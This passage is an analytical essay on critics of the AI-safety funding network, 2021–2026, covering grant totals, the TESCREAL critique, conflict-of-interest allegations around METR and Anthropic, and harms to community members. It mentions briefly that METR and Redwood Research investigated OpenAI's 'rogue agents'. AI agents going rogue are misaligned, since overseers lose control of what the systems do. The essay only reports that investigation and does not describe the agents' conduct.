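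## Critics of the funding network and the community, 2021–2026

As groups like MIRI gained lawmakers' attention, critics looked more closely at who funded them. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the distrust with "propaganda money". Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn of an AI catastrophe. He is a venture capitalist, and by April 2026 he had launched his own AI super PAC, a fund for political campaigning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

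### Counting the money

In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruists had given half a billion dollars to work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She took her data from funders' websites and public lists of grants, and excluded money for nearer problems such as fairness, privacy and jobs. The Latvian news site Press.lv cites a later count of about $780 million from Open Philanthropy and $117 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in a network of more than 300 organisations.

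The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund looks about right. The fund granted about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives $34.3 million for 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI. The three years total about $91 million, including some money for other causes.

Open Philanthropy's $780 million is harder to confirm. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, cite Open Philanthropy's own records for $330 million in grants to the field by 2023. If Weiss-Blatt's count runs to late 2025, Open Philanthropy would have had to give another $450 million in about two years. That is possible, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of its money, gave a little over $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The count probably also includes grants that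 Open Philanthropy files under other headings, such as recruiting and training people, and which of these to include is a matter of judgement. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, so a total for "AI safety" grants could easily include money that helped to build AI.

Weiss-Blatt left the largest gift out of both her early totals. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a vast quantity of it unasked. In a post on X, saved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that her totals of $500 million and $883 million should be about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

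Adding the gift to the grants combines money that one institute received with money that funders paid out. If the institute passes some of the gift on to groups already in the count, those dollars are counted twice. Selling so much of a joke currency would also have pushed its price down. Still, including the gift changes the estimate of who funds the institute. In a 2023 review, Weiss-Blatt wrote that nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk. With Buterin's gift included at its paper value, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion for that to be true.

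A much larger figure circulated in 2026. The Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The group put Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) at the centre of the network. But Coefficient has directed only about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and much of that went to work such as malaria prevention.

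Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* is the likely source of the $37.8 billion. It reached exactly that figure by valuing a promise from Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. If the Bull Moose Project used this estimate, the money it calls "pledged" has been promised to charity in general, and its value depends on Anthropic's share price.

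Even $1.5 billion over a decade is small next to what companies spend on building AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day. Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023 alone. These comparisons are a reply to the charge that the field is rich, but not to the charge that it has bought influence, because most of the companies' money goes on buildings and chips, and a few million dollars can pay for a lot of policy papers. The industry's spending on lobbying and political advertising is a better comparison for influence.

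### Did the money make the movement?

Weiss-Blatt concludes that the network is "a top down one", not a grassroots movement. Campos and Schiff are more sympathetic but also describe an "elite-led project", unlike the public movements for the climate or animal welfare. So the concentration of funding isn't really in dispute, but it is harder to tell whether the donors created the worry or found people who already had it. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for about 15 years when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI.

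Glasspool Malone and Malone give the more careful version of the charge in a partisan essay against AI regulation, writing that "None of this requires a conspiracy." They argue that donors pay for the researchers who define a threat, the fellowships that train the next experts and the journalists who explain it. These people may all be sincere, but they cite one another until a shared opinion looks like an independent consensus. Bayes' rule supports this complaint, since 300 organisations with the same few funders are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. The views of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades building neural networks before he left Google in 2023 to warn about them, deserve more weight.

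Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In China, 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the campaign has either failed or not been the main influence on public opinion. Testing Sacks's claim would require comparing opinion before and after the spending, and in similar countries where the network spends little.

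Journalism would be easier to study. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes how the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries, partly with money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Researchers could compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk and with the fellows' own earlier work. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

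Luke Muehlhauser, who left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, thinks both critics and supporters overstate the importance of publicity. In *lukeprog’s quick takes*, he credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes on things like export controls and company safety policies. This makes "propaganda" a poor description of what the money buys. But quiet policy work is harder for the public to see, which gives critics a better reason to ask for disclosure.

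### Ideology and present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the ideas themselves. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the thinking behind much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups now.

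The Singularity Institute's origins on the Extropians list support part of this genealogy. A 1996 email from Nick Bostrom to the Extropians is also some evidence of the alleged attitudes. It contained a racial slur and the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email. But one old message can't show what thousands of people believe today. A survey of attitudes among AI researchers and safety advocates, with similar professionals for comparison, would be far better evidence.

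An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical idea of correlation, which Gebru's fellow critics of biased algorithms rely on. Origins matter more when judging goals. Someone who wants to build a machine that serves "humanity" has to decide what counts as a good future, and it is reasonable to ask who has been making that decision.

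People in the bundle also disagree about whether to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who wrote a manifesto for cosmism, wants to build it soon, while MIRI wants governments to forbid it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks that they can write safety protocols for. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they consider a system with undefined uses a poor candidate for safe engineering. In practice, their advice and MIRI's halt would both stop companies from building AGI. The accusation of using safety as an excuse to build AGI fits a company that sells it better than it fits MIRI, which wants nobody to build it.

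Researchers have tested part of a separate charge, that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

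That is good evidence about the public, but legislators have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. A critic who calls this funding a distraction would need some reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or surveillance. Campos and Schiff report that AI ethics has had unusual success with governments, whose AI strategies very often discuss it at length.

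Preventing malaria is a more likely alternative use of the money. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. In a world of 8 billion people, the AI spending would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 80,000, and nobody knows whether it did. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with appeals about global poverty and then turning to AI. The spending of the movement's biggest funder, Coefficient, doesn't fit that description well. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, though it calls the health money a one-off surge.

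Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Research on biased hiring programs and research on runaway superintelligence would then compete for money on how much harm each prevents. That harm would be no easier to estimate, but neither side could win the quarrel by defining the other's work as something other than AI safety.

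### The community as researchers see it

The information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community maintains its beliefs. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* analyses four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the same circle and ends up building language models at a tech company. They say this story is close to a path that real people take. They conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that outsiders need to understand this to judge the community's claims.

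The method can show how beliefs spread, but not whether they are false. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Climate scientists also train students, hold conferences and award prizes, so a comparison would help to show whether the AI safety community is unusually closed. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk offers limited evidence of openness to criticism, because both first prizes went to essays that challenged arguments for expecting powerful or dangerous AI soon. The community could still have ignored the winning essays.

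The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises the stronger claim that the field depends on a sense of urgency it keeps reproducing, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear of China. That fear is common, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks cites the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI, while MIRI collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation.

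Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue of *First Monday* that carried this research, say that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, academic peer review is a less neutral standard than critics of the safety community sometimes assume.

### Who gains from the alarm?

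A charity that warns of disaster raises more money when people are frightened, and a company can make its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, rather than by sowing doubt as the cigarette makers did. Glasspool Malone and Malone add that strict rules help large companies, because a $10 million bill for safety tests would be a nuisance to Anthropic but would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million. They report that in 2026 Anthropic committed $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

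A warning is less informative if its source has a motive to give it. Suppose a charity would warn of danger 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the danger was 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 12% after hearing the charity's warning. Someone with nothing to gain might give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 6% if it weren't, and that warning should raise the same listener's estimate to about 53%. This discount applies only when listeners rely on the charity's word, not when the charity publishes an argument or experiment that others can check.

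Defenders of people who warn about AI risk often point to what those people stand to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic two months before his equity vested, warning that the labs were gambling with humanity's survival. It would also be odd for a company's allies to call for a pause, since that would stop its main product.

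Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputes the usual account of Coxon's story. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before working at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his departure was part of a media strategy. Goertzel is building AGI, so he has an interest of his own. If his account is right, Coxon's sacrifice is still evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence that something he saw inside the labs frightened him. What Coxon wrote about AI before the labs hired him would settle much of the dispute.

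The same month, the Substack writer Kevin Bass made the most specific financial allegation. He claimed that stories of AI doom raise the value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, and that the stake helps to pay for METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Forbes had put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient.

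Moskovitz's answer deals with personal profit, but charities may still receive more if Anthropic does well, which could make them reluctant to harm it. The Next Web noticed a related problem, which is that a fall in AI shares could also shrink the budget for checking AI companies. However, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in January 2026, and a halt of the kind MIRI wants would probably destroy much of the stake's value. The donation doesn't look like part of a plan to increase that value, though $10 million is small next to $7 billion.

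METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced $71 million in new commitments over six months but did not say who had promised most of the money, according to Glasspool Malone and Malone. Publishing the donors' names would be an easy improvement. The investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents is somewhat reassuring, because METR and Redwood Research, which has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, reported facts very embarrassing for OpenAI. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. A stricter test would compare METR's findings on Anthropic's models with those of government evaluators who tested the same models and don't depend on these donors.

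### Harm to members and to judgement

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, wrote on LessWrong in October 2021 that she had suffered a psychotic break later in 2017, and connected it with the atmosphere at and around MIRI. By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and people told her that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She said that others in the community had also had breakdowns. A former member's account of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, had prompted her to write.

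Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, answered that Taylor had left out the influence of a circle around Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. He thought this circle had more to do with the breakdowns than MIRI did. Taylor disputed that, and the exchange didn't settle it. An illness can have several causes, and former colleagues and forum readers aren't in a good position to separate them.

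Comparing rates would be more informative. Suppose one young adult in 2,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given year. A community of 1,000 young adults would then have one every two years on average, and several in a single year would be a warning sign. That still wouldn't show that the community caused them, because people who are already vulnerable may be drawn to a group that talks about the end of the world. Someone whom both sides trust could interview former staff in confidence and compare them with, for example, doctoral students of the same age. But Taylor's complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on whether the community causes psychosis, because staff who can't discuss their work with colleagues or friends have fewer people to tell them when their fears are out of proportion.

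The same isolation could harm the community's judgement about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who formed their own intellectual community outside universities avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Campos and Schiff note that researchers in the field often share their work on forums without formal peer review, and that only a minority of staff at MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute had a background in technical AI research.

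They also record decisions that may have brought the danger closer. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which some in the community now consider a main cause of the race to build AGI. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. This is plausible, but the same test should apply to the successes, because many of the safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded might also have found another donor.

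Some insiders have acted on such doubts. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone closed one of its core programmes because it was seriously concerned that the work might be speeding up AI, and couldn't tell whether the effect had been good or bad.
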